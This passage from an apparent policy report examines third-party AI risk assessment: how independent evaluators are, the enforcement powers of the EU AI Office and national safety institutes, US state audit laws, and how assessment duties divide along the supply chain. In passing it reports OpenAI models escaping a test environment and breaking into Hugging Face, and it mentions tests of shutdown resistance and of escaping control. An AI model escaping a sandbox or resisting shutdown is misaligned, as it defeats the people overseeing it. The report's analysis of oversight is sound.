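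### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, first wrote about its members' ties to the AI industry in late November. People involved in the project referred him to AEF-1 in response. In a post of 3 December, he argues that the standard would miss many of the conflicts that worry him. He describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to evaluate it, with money from their father, who is also an investor. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

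Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection is that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or has an offer to join it next month. Scientific journals usually count recent interests as well. PNAS, for example, considers those from the previous 48 months relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, and METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

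His source is METR's own report, which suggests that METR was more open than the checklist required. That counts in METR's favour, but it also supports his criticism of AEF-1, since another evaluator could have completed the same checklist without disclosing past work or job offers. Adding these to the checklist would take little effort, whereas excluding everyone with such a history would rule out many of the people who know how to test advanced models, because they learned to do it at a developer.

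Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator but does not bar the developer's competitors from doing so. He gives the example of Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such a conflict might make an evaluator too harsh on its investor's rival, rather than too lenient. Two American heart associations let experts with similar ties discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator could likewise let an employee with a conflict of interest run tests but not write the conclusions.

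An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still rely on donations from people whose wealth depends on AI companies, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets those stakes go undisclosed. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers or at their direction. As stated, that rule does not cover an outside investor or a former employee who has kept shares. METR has many donors and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single donor is likely to control it, but donors with similar investments could still have similar preferences.

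A disclosure form cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The founder in Bak-Coleman's story also fears that an unfavourable report will mean no invitation to do the next one. Every evaluator that relies on voluntary access has this problem, and disclosing it adds nothing that readers couldn't have guessed. It is also hard to detect, because an evaluator may choose the milder of two defensible sentences without the developer threatening anyone.

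### An independent audit of the wrong thing

Even fully independent assessors could be working within a badly designed system. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September that such a system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, or do more to protect AI companies than people. It cited research suggesting that New York's audit law for hiring tools was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

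The hiring tool shows how an audit could protect the company. Suppose an auditor with no ties to the vendor has a contract to check only selection rates by race and sex, and finds that both meet the four-fifths rule. It does not check career breaks or disability. The vendor can then advertise the audit, and may point to it when a rejected nurse complains. The auditor is honest and the result is accurate, but applicants may be worse off than with no audit because the hospital group now has a reason not to look further.

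When a vendor sets the scope of an audit, the auditor could report what it did not examine as prominently as what it did, and ask for the right to extend the scope if it finds something unexpected. The vendor might reasonably want to limit the cost. A fixed budget for the auditor's own questions would limit it without letting the vendor choose those questions.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

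Anthropic agrees that developers should not pay their evaluators. Stanciuc reports that when Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, it said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Some evaluators, such as METR, can rely on donations instead of payment from developers, but donations are an unreliable way to fund work that may be needed every few months for every advanced model.

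A levy would be more dependable. Suppose a government charged five developers €20 million a year each and paid evaluators from the €100 million. A developer that disliked a report could not withhold its share. The fund would also have to pay for computing, or evaluators would still rely on free tokens from the companies they assess. But a levy changes only who pays the evaluators. If developers still chose them, evaluators would have to please developers to receive any of the money.

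For that reason, a levy works better if a regulator also assigns the evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this combination on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

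The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It also depended on a quantity that a second person could measure at the same chimney. Nobody can take a similar second measurement to check an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. A regulator could check some other evaluations by repeating them, or by planting faults for evaluators to find.

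Random assignment also requires several qualified evaluators to choose from. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single pilot in early 2026 in which METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By November, METR had embedded roles at two of those companies. A regulator drawing lots among so few organisations would often pick the same one. The AI Office's plan to score evaluators could help identify more candidates. It would be easier to start random assignment with hiring tools, because far more firms can compare selection rates than can test whether a model might escape human control.

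Assigning evaluators would also shift influence to the regulator, which may have its own interests. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might favour a lenient evaluator, and one that has just approved a model might not welcome evidence that the approval was a mistake. Publishing the reasons for each appointment would make a biased choice easier to notice.

Stronger publication rights are easier to introduce, since a developer and an evaluator can write them into a contract. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives the best argument for them. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. She argues that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent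 and which are too friendly to the companies. Publication therefore partly makes up for weaknesses in other aspects of an evaluator's independence.

METR's November assessment fell well short of the ideal Cotra had set out six weeks earlier. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but she does not settle what should happen when evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable. A neutral person could decide disputed redactions, with the developer having to show what harm publication would do. Alternatively, a smaller group that does not depend on the developer could receive the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress demand the unredacted assessment from Anthropic. A second evaluator with no part in the original work could also read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

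The remaining pressures need their own contract terms. A developer could guarantee access for three years and agree to end it early only for a stated cause, such as a leak, so that one critical report would not put the next assessment at risk. Evaluators could bar staff from working on assessments of a company while discussing a job with it, and from joining a company within a year of assessing it. The one-year wait would make recruitment harder for evaluators, who already compete with much richer employers, so they might have to pay higher salaries.

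A city could adopt several of these ideas for hiring tools without waiting for agreement on how to assess the most advanced models. It could charge vendors a fee for each product, choose the auditor itself, require the audit to cover career breaks and disability, and publish the full results except for applicants' personal details. The auditor would no longer need the vendor's goodwill to get paid or to publish, but it would still need to see how the résumé parser handles a missing date, which the vendor might refuse to show.

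## Who can require an assessment and act on its result

Authority in risk assessment is the power to demand information, to run tests or order someone else to run them, and to restrict a model or product if the results are bad. Without it, an auditor cannot make a vendor show how the résumé parser in a hiring tool handles a missing date, however skilled or independent the auditor is.

Authority and competence often belong to different organisations. METR knows how to assess an advanced model but can enter a developer's offices only by invitation. A city can order an audit of every hiring tool even if nobody it employs can tell a good audit from a bad one. A body may also have only some of the powers it needs. If it can demand documents but not run tests, it has to trust the developer's results. A body that can test a model but not restrict it may be able to do little about a danger it finds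 except tell people.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose.

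The Act lets the developer do all this itself, but a developer that signs the Code of Practice agrees to have qualified, independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test for each systemic risk. It doesn't need external evaluators for a particular risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model that the Code accepts as a point of comparison, or if it has searched seriously for evaluators and failed to find any.

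Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. A developer releasing a smaller version of a model should not have to wait while biologists repeat a test that the larger version has passed. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether the two models are similar enough, and an outside opinion on that would be useful. The exception for a failed search stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but developers are the evaluators' main customers, so they have some influence over whether the shortage continues.

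Signing the Code is also optional and does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Schwab and colleagues explain that only a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard the EU has formally recognised, can create one, and that none exists for general-purpose models. They add that the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every developer. A developer that does not sign must satisfy Article 55 in some other way, which need not involve an external evaluator.

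### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. The Office's main powers are to demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

Suppose a developer reports that its model gives a novice no useful help with making a biological weapon. The Office could ask for the test results behind that claim. If the results were inconclusive, it could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If those tests revealed a serious risk, it could ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

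How early the Office can step in is less clear. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a New York Times investigation, summarised by Uuk, found that the Act generally exempts testing before release. This made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The exemption seriously limits the Office's otherwise strong powers, because an assessor who wants to prevent harm would want to intervene at this stage.

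The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects developers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or carry systemic risk, drafted the necessary documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU and found the Office very cooperative before August. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models, so the hiring vendor can now report a developer that withholds information.

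### What 36 people can do

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times later counted about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks to investigate one question at Anthropic. At that rate, if half of the 36 officials did nothing but similar investigations, they could run roughly seven at a time and about 33 a year. If ten developers each released three models a year and the Office wanted to check four risks in each, it would need 120 investigations a year. Many checks would take far less work than METR's, and the Office can hire outside experts, but it still could not examine everything closely.

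The EU's AI Office will have to choose what to investigate. AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) expects the Office to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. It adds that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase the staff to 160 by 2030. Relying on complaints can work well where victims know that something has gone wrong, but it is a poor way to find a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet. The Office would do better to reserve some investigations for models that nobody has complained about.

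Martino Lena points out that developers still make many of the judgements that determine whether a model looks safe, and often present them as technical details. More staff would not solve this problem. In tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success because it assumed the model was able to do the task but unwilling. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 30. It would score 70 per cent under OpenAI's rule, but a developer that counted refusals as failures would report 40 per cent.

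OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one, and the company disclosed it. Martino Lena argues that nothing obliges a developer to identify it as a choice. She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the stages at which developers make such decisions, and that each developer record what it decided and why. This would help a small team compare companies quickly, but it would not establish which score should prevent a release.

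### Institutes that test by agreement

AISI, the British institute, has no legal power to make a company share a model or change one that does badly in its tests. It relies on developers' goodwill for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before release. But Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

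This weakness may partly explain why developers cooperate, since a company has less to fear from showing a fault to a body that can't fine it. But a developer can also withdraw when cooperation becomes inconvenient, which could well be when its model is unusually dangerous or a competitor is about to release its own.

The British government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published the following month by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy. They include the lack of statutory powers to access models, have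 safety claims independently verified, require evidence of safety before release and stop a release. Access alone would fill only the first of these gaps, and an inspector who found a dangerous model would still need the power to stop its release.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily, so the framework does not let the centre require a test. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not judge what the tests would cover or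 what would count as a bad result.

The centre also looks weaker than AISI as an institution. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee had approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself oblige developers to submit their models.

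### American state laws

With no general federal law, states have started to write their own, and California, New York and Illinois now have similar statutes for large developers of the most capable models. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), named after the Illinois law, explains that these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, send assessments of those risks to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The statutes differ most on whether they require a check by someone outside the company.

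| Law or proposal | Outside assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yearly independent audit | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State designates expert auditors, but nobody has to hire one | Criteria due by January 2028 |
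| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may check compliance with state law | From January 2029 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Officials study whether to designate such auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| Federal "Great American AI Act" | Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors | Discussion draft |

Illinois has the first compulsory audit of frontier AI developers in the United States. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the rules on its safety framework, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements.

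This audit examines the company more than the model. If the framework promises a test of hacking ability, the auditor checks that the company ran the test and responded to the result as promised. The law does not require the auditor to attack the model independently or to decide whether the test was hard enough. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with specific promises.

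The state may also see only part of the report, because the developer can redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, and DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full version. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Redaction can matter a lot, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows, because the most informative evidence may also be the most confidential.

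The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation. These fines are about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company with just over $500 million, and far less for the largest developers, compared with 3 per cent in the EU. Publicity may be the stronger sanction, since the developer has to publish a summary of the findings on its website.

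### Independent verification organisations

Some legislators want outside checks on AI companies but doubt that a government agency can do them, so they have turned to independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private or nonprofit bodies that assess AI models and systems. A government designates or licenses them and oversees them.

California adopted a mild version of this in September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads the agency, loses its independence or lets its security lapse.

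An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO, and designation does not mean that the state endorses any model. Unlike the Illinois law, the statute covers all kinds of AI systems, so the vendor of the hiring tool could have an IVO assess it.

An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with California law and stricter ones for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed the commission in August, so California will assess auditors' competence without having decided what level of safety they should look for.

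Supporters want a way to find out whether safeguards work without taking the developer's word for it, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors to accounting firms. A practical argument for using private organisations is that they can usually pay more and hire faster than a public agency, which matters when the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people.

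The accounting comparison also suggests a risk, since accountants depend on the clients they audit. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. SB 813 improves the assessors but still lets companies select them. The Federation proposes going further, with a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

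The bill's main opponent was the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Workday, the defendant in the hiring lawsuit. It argued that California was designating auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. It also objected that the bill required neither minimum experience nor independent validation of an applicant's methods, so the state could endorse organisations of very different quality.

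These are serious criticisms, and New York City's experience with hiring audits supports them. But the complaint about weak qualifications is more a reason for the agency to write demanding criteria, which it still has time to do, than to have no criteria. The Alliance preferred that companies run risk management programmes and write their own impact assessments, which would leave the assessment with the party that has most to gain from a good result.

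The Alliance also questioned the claim that the audits are voluntary. Under SB 813, a court hearing a case about harm from an AI system may treat an audit of the system as relevant but not conclusive. The Alliance feared that companies would therefore feel obliged to buy audits in case they were sued. That pressure, which supporters might welcome, would encourage companies to look for audits that help in court, and these may not be the ones most likely to find faults.

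The industry was divided. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both Californian bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A large developer can afford an audit more easily than a small competitor, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the rules are demanding.

Others would begin with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to learn more before regulating further, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the claims. The approach depends on those checks, so California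 will need to strengthen its evaluation system to avoid having to take the companies' evidence on trust.

### What experts think of audits before release

None of these American laws requires an outside test of a model before its release, though many specialists think such a test would help. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 safety measures developers could take would effectively reduce each of four systemic risks.

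Between 62 and 87 per cent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and 98 per cent thought them technically feasible. The definition allowed the auditor to be either a government or a private body with suitable access to the model. Agreement was 70 to 86 per cent for risk assessments before release and 70 to 91 per cent for reporting of safety incidents. So the experts did not regard audits as clearly better than the alternatives, and most of them endorsed several measures.

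The survey measured opinions about the measures, not their results. The researchers selected participants for their prominence in the field, and about 40 per cent came from nonprofits but only 8 per cent, or six people, from industry. The questions also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, all of which are in doubt. An expert could agree that a well-run compulsory audit would reduce risk and still expect a voluntary one, supervised by 36 officials, to achieve little.

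### Twenty jurisdictions

Outside the EU and the United States, compulsory assessment is even rarer. Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. Five researchers used the same search terms in every jurisdiction and an eight-step test to decide which documents to include. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in their original form and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and checking claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

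Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required an organisation to assess itself, while 30 provided for assessment by an independent third party. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's had the power to act on its findings.

The EU appears to have the only binding duty on developers to evaluate their models that is designed for the most capable models, though South Korea may have a more general one. The paper mainly concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer, but its detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law among the binding provisions that apply to whoever built the model. The Korean law covers "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that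 use AI, and it names no catastrophic risk.

The percentages also have limitations. The team recorded one provision for each section of a document, so a long guidance paper counts for more than a short statute. It studied what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them. Non-binding rules can also have force, and a Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The team based its four areas partly on the EU Act, so the EU looks more complete than it might under another scheme.

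Where no law requires an assessment, some governments use powers they already have to require one. Japan requires testing from companies that want to sell generative AI to the government, and another check after a major update. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its own agencies to assess AI systems, including whether they can shut a system down without resistance. Neither government can compel a developer that does not want its business, but developers may comply to win a large enough customer.

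The hospital group could use this method. It has no legal power to inspect the résumé parser, but it could refuse to buy the tool unless the vendor let an auditor test how it handles missing dates and agreed to a new test whenever the vendor changed the underlying model. One hospital might be too small a customer to insist on these terms, but the vendor would find it harder to refuse several hospitals that all required them. The developer of the underlying model has thousands of other clients and might still ignore them.

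## Principles for dividing the work between developers, modifiers and deployers

Even if the hospital group persuades the vendor to allow a test of the résumé parser, they still have to agree on who runs the test, who pays for it and who must act if the result is bad. They may also want the developer to do part of the work. Writers on AI governance have proposed several principles for dividing such tasks. These often assign the work to different parties, because the party that gains most from a product may not understand it or be able to change it.

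### Five principles

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sets out four principles: control, foreseeability, capability and benefit. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list that leaves out benefit and adds each party's contribution to the risk.

Under the principle of control, whoever can change part of a system should be responsible for that part. Product safety law gives manufacturers the main duties because they control the product's design. In the hiring case, the developer would be responsible for the model, the vendor for the parser and the ranking, and the hospital group for the cut-off.

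Foreseeability concerns the harms that a party can reasonably anticipate and prevent. Teichmann expects a developer to look for hazards that could arise in many products, such as bias, and an employer to look for discrimination in its own hiring. If each party has to make the assessment suited to its stage, none of them can claim that the harm was someone else's responsibility.

Capability covers skills, money and technical access. A developer can find out whether its model repeats personal data from its training set, and can retrain the model if it does. An employer that only sees the finished product can do neither. But the employer, unlike the developer, can compare the tool's choices with how well its new nurses do their jobs.

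The principle of benefit resembles the polluter-pays rule. In Teichmann's example, a bank that saves money by automating credit decisions should spend some of the saving on checking them. All three parties benefit from the hiring tool, so this principle is more useful for dividing the cost than for choosing who does the work. Suppose the tool saves the hospital group €80,000 a year in recruiters' time, the group pays the vendor €20,000, and the vendor pays the developer €1,000 of that. Ignoring other costs, the group gains €60,000, the vendor €19,000 and the developer €1,000. If they shared the cost of an €8,000 test in proportion to these gains, they would pay €6,000, €1,900 and €100. Although the developer's share is small, a developer with thousands of such customers could afford one large test that served them all.

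Contribution concerns who created or increased the risk, and that party may not be the one that now controls it. The hospital group could control a risk it did not create by asking recruiters to read rejected applications and catch the parser's mistakes. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download has contributed to the risks but can no longer do much about them.

### The rule in the Berkeley profile

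Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) offer a working rule in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for developers of the most advanced models. Under the rule, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the chain.

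Several organisations can therefore have the same task. For example, the developer and the vendor should both test how the model treats missing dates, because both can. When no organisation has enough information to complete a task, the one with the most should attempt it. For instance, nobody can fully trace a fault that leads many employers to reject the same applicant, but the vendor should try because it sees more of the fault than any one employer does.

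The rule also covers organisations that could develop the capability, such as a vendor that employs no one who knows how to test for bias but could hire someone who does.

Barrett and colleagues say the developer should run the tests that require direct access to the model or its training data, and identify foreseeable uses and misuses. The developer should also pass on what others need to know. Modifiers and deployers should assess their own uses, ask for missing information and report serious faults to the developer if other products could have them too. A vendor that substantially extends the model through further training should also consider following the guidance for developers, since the new version may have abilities that the original lacked.

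This is a good rule for deciding who should at least attempt an assessment, but it does not settle who goes first when duties overlap, or whose conclusion counts when two assessments disagree. Each organisation also judges its own capability, so a vendor that wants to avoid a test has a reason to understate what it could do. Because the rule ignores who benefits, the most capable organisation could end up doing unpaid work for everyone else.

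### Where the principles conflict

The table applies the five principles to three problems: a bias in the developer's model that causes harm only in hiring, a fault caused by combining parts, and a small clinic's inability to test the tool it uses.

| Principle | Bias in the model | Fault in the combination | Clinic that cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Developer, though the vendor can work around it | Vendor and hospital group | Clinic for its use of the tool, vendor for the product |
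| Foreseeability | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Capability | Vendor to find it, developer to remove it | Vendor | Vendor |
| Benefit | All three | All of them | Mainly clinic and vendor |
| Contribution | Developer and vendor | Everyone who supplied or set a part | Vendor, and the clinic if it uses the tool unchecked |

Suppose the developer's model tends to describe people who have taken time off work as less committed. Someone using it to write a short story would barely notice, but in the hiring tool the same tendency could keep people from getting jobs. The developer introduced the bias, and only the developer can remove it from the model itself. But the vendor chose to compare applicants with the model, so it is better placed to foresee the harm.

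The conflict is smaller if the parties treat finding the bias and removing it as separate tasks. The vendor should test for the bias because it knows what to look for. The developer should correct the model if the bias affects many products. Until then, the vendor can instruct the model to ignore career breaks, check that this works and stop selling the tool if it doesn't. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make a similar argument about models that reproduce sensitive training data. Correcting the model is more reliable than adding separate safeguards to every product.

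However, a correction that helps one product may harm another. A careers service built on the same model might need to warn its users that many employers dislike gaps in a résumé. The developer could reasonably decide to document the model's tendency and let each vendor handle it.

The work is harder to divide when harm comes from a combination of parts. Suppose the vendor bought its parser from a specialist firm. The parser loses the dates of an applicant's career break, and the ranking lowers her score from 70 to 55. The hospital group's cut-off is 60, so no recruiter reads her application. A recruiter would have read it if the parser had kept the dates, the ranking had penalised their absence less, or the cut-off had been 50.

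If a party contributes whenever the harm would not have happened without its choice, then the parser's maker, the vendor and the hospital group each contributed fully. Reed and colleagues point out that these choices may all be reasonable on their own terms, in which case nobody is fully responsible morally. For risk assessment, though, it matters more who could have examined the parts together beforehand, and here that is the vendor. It can't know every customer's cut-off, but it can test a range of them and warn customers which ones produce a large gap between applicants with and without career breaks.

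*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about dangerous capabilities. If a company builds a coding assistant that is much more capable than the model inside it, that company is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. The model's developer should still assess the model with the standard kinds of added software, and explain what its tests were for and what they could not show.

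The clinic has twelve staff and hires three nurses a year. Under the principles of benefit and control, it should check the tool it uses. But it has nobody who can do so, and paying someone would not help, because 40 applications are too few to detect any but a very large bias. The vendor could combine results from hundreds of clinics and include the cost in its price. The clinic would keep the tasks that need no statistics, such as following the instructions, having someone read the rejected applications and reporting complaints.

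Teichmann likewise argues that a small firm adapting an openly released model should document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, but should not have to correct the model itself. A lighter duty for the clinic is sensible, but it is only fair if the vendor has a heavier one, because an applicant loses as much when a small employer wrongly rejects her as when a large one does.

### The case for the deployer and the case for the developer

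One argument for giving the deployer the main duty is that a hiring tool rejects no applicants until an employer, such as a hospital group, uses it. Only the employer knows the jobs and the applicants, and it can stop using the tool the same day. Anyone else has to predict the tool's effects in a workplace they have never seen.

Incentives also support this position. An employer that has to answer for the result has reason to demand evidence from vendors and reject products without it, and vendors would then need evidence from developers. Teichmann warns that if the whole duty lay with the provider, deployers might use AI recklessly on the grounds that the provider had certified it. Reed and colleagues would also keep the organisation using an AI system primarily responsible to its regulator, because that organisation runs the service in which the AI acts.

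New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which binds only employers, comes close to this arrangement. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5 per cent of employers had posted the required reports. The law may have failed for several reasons, but the finding suggests that employers' demands will not reliably reach suppliers further up the chain. Reed and colleagues explain why even a willing employer may be unable to get the information it needs from suppliers. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when the parts are combined in use.

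The argument for assigning risk assessment to the developer is that one correction can reach every product built on its model. If 500 vendors build on the model, a duty on deployers would require thousands of employers to find the same fault separately, and most of them have neither the staff nor the computing power to look for it. Deployers also can't be relied on to assess the gravest misuse, such as a cyberattack, because the deployer is then the attacker.

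But a developer that had to answer for every use might forbid the difficult ones. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on developers could make them overly restrictive about what others may do with their models. The developer in the hiring case could ban recruitment uses altogether, which would prevent the harm from a bad hiring tool but also the benefit of a good one. A perfect model also would not have helped the applicant whose dates the parser lost.

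Those who favour assessment by developers and those who favour assessment by deployers usually have different risks in mind. The case for the developer is stronger for capability-based risks, and the case for the deployer is stronger for use-based ones. Both sides also tend to overlook the vendor, which appears in every row of the table. Williams and colleagues think that rules requiring developers to reduce the risks from modification will be necessary, and that rules for modifiers may also be warranted where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

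### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons for them, and can change their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

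The study covered 24 risks in seven groups, from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and systems that pursue the wrong goals. Experts rated seven kinds of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for each risk they knew about. Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and standards organisations, received a median of 4 or 5 for most of them. People affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

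One participant compared developers to social media platforms, arguing that the platform is the best place to intervene even though individuals share the false stories. Saeri and colleagues add that for some of the most severe risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, action by deployers or users would be too late or too small in scale.

These ratings show what specialists expect of developers, but not whether developers can do it. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked for a single number. One expert could have given developers a 4 for discrimination because their models cause it, and another because developers have the skill to reduce it. Both could still have doubted that a developer could assess a particular hospital's hiring. The researchers also asked about addressing a risk, which includes much more than assessing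 it.

The experts also didn't have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so they could give developers a 5 and still rate deployers highly. Saeri and colleagues report that deployers received moderate to high ratings for many risks. The study therefore can't show how much of the work each party should do.

A larger study might not settle it either. Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreements about responsibility largely normative, meaning they depend more on values than on missing facts. Two people can agree on exactly how the parser, the ranking and the cut-off led to a rejection, and still disagree about whether the distant cause or the immediate one matters more.

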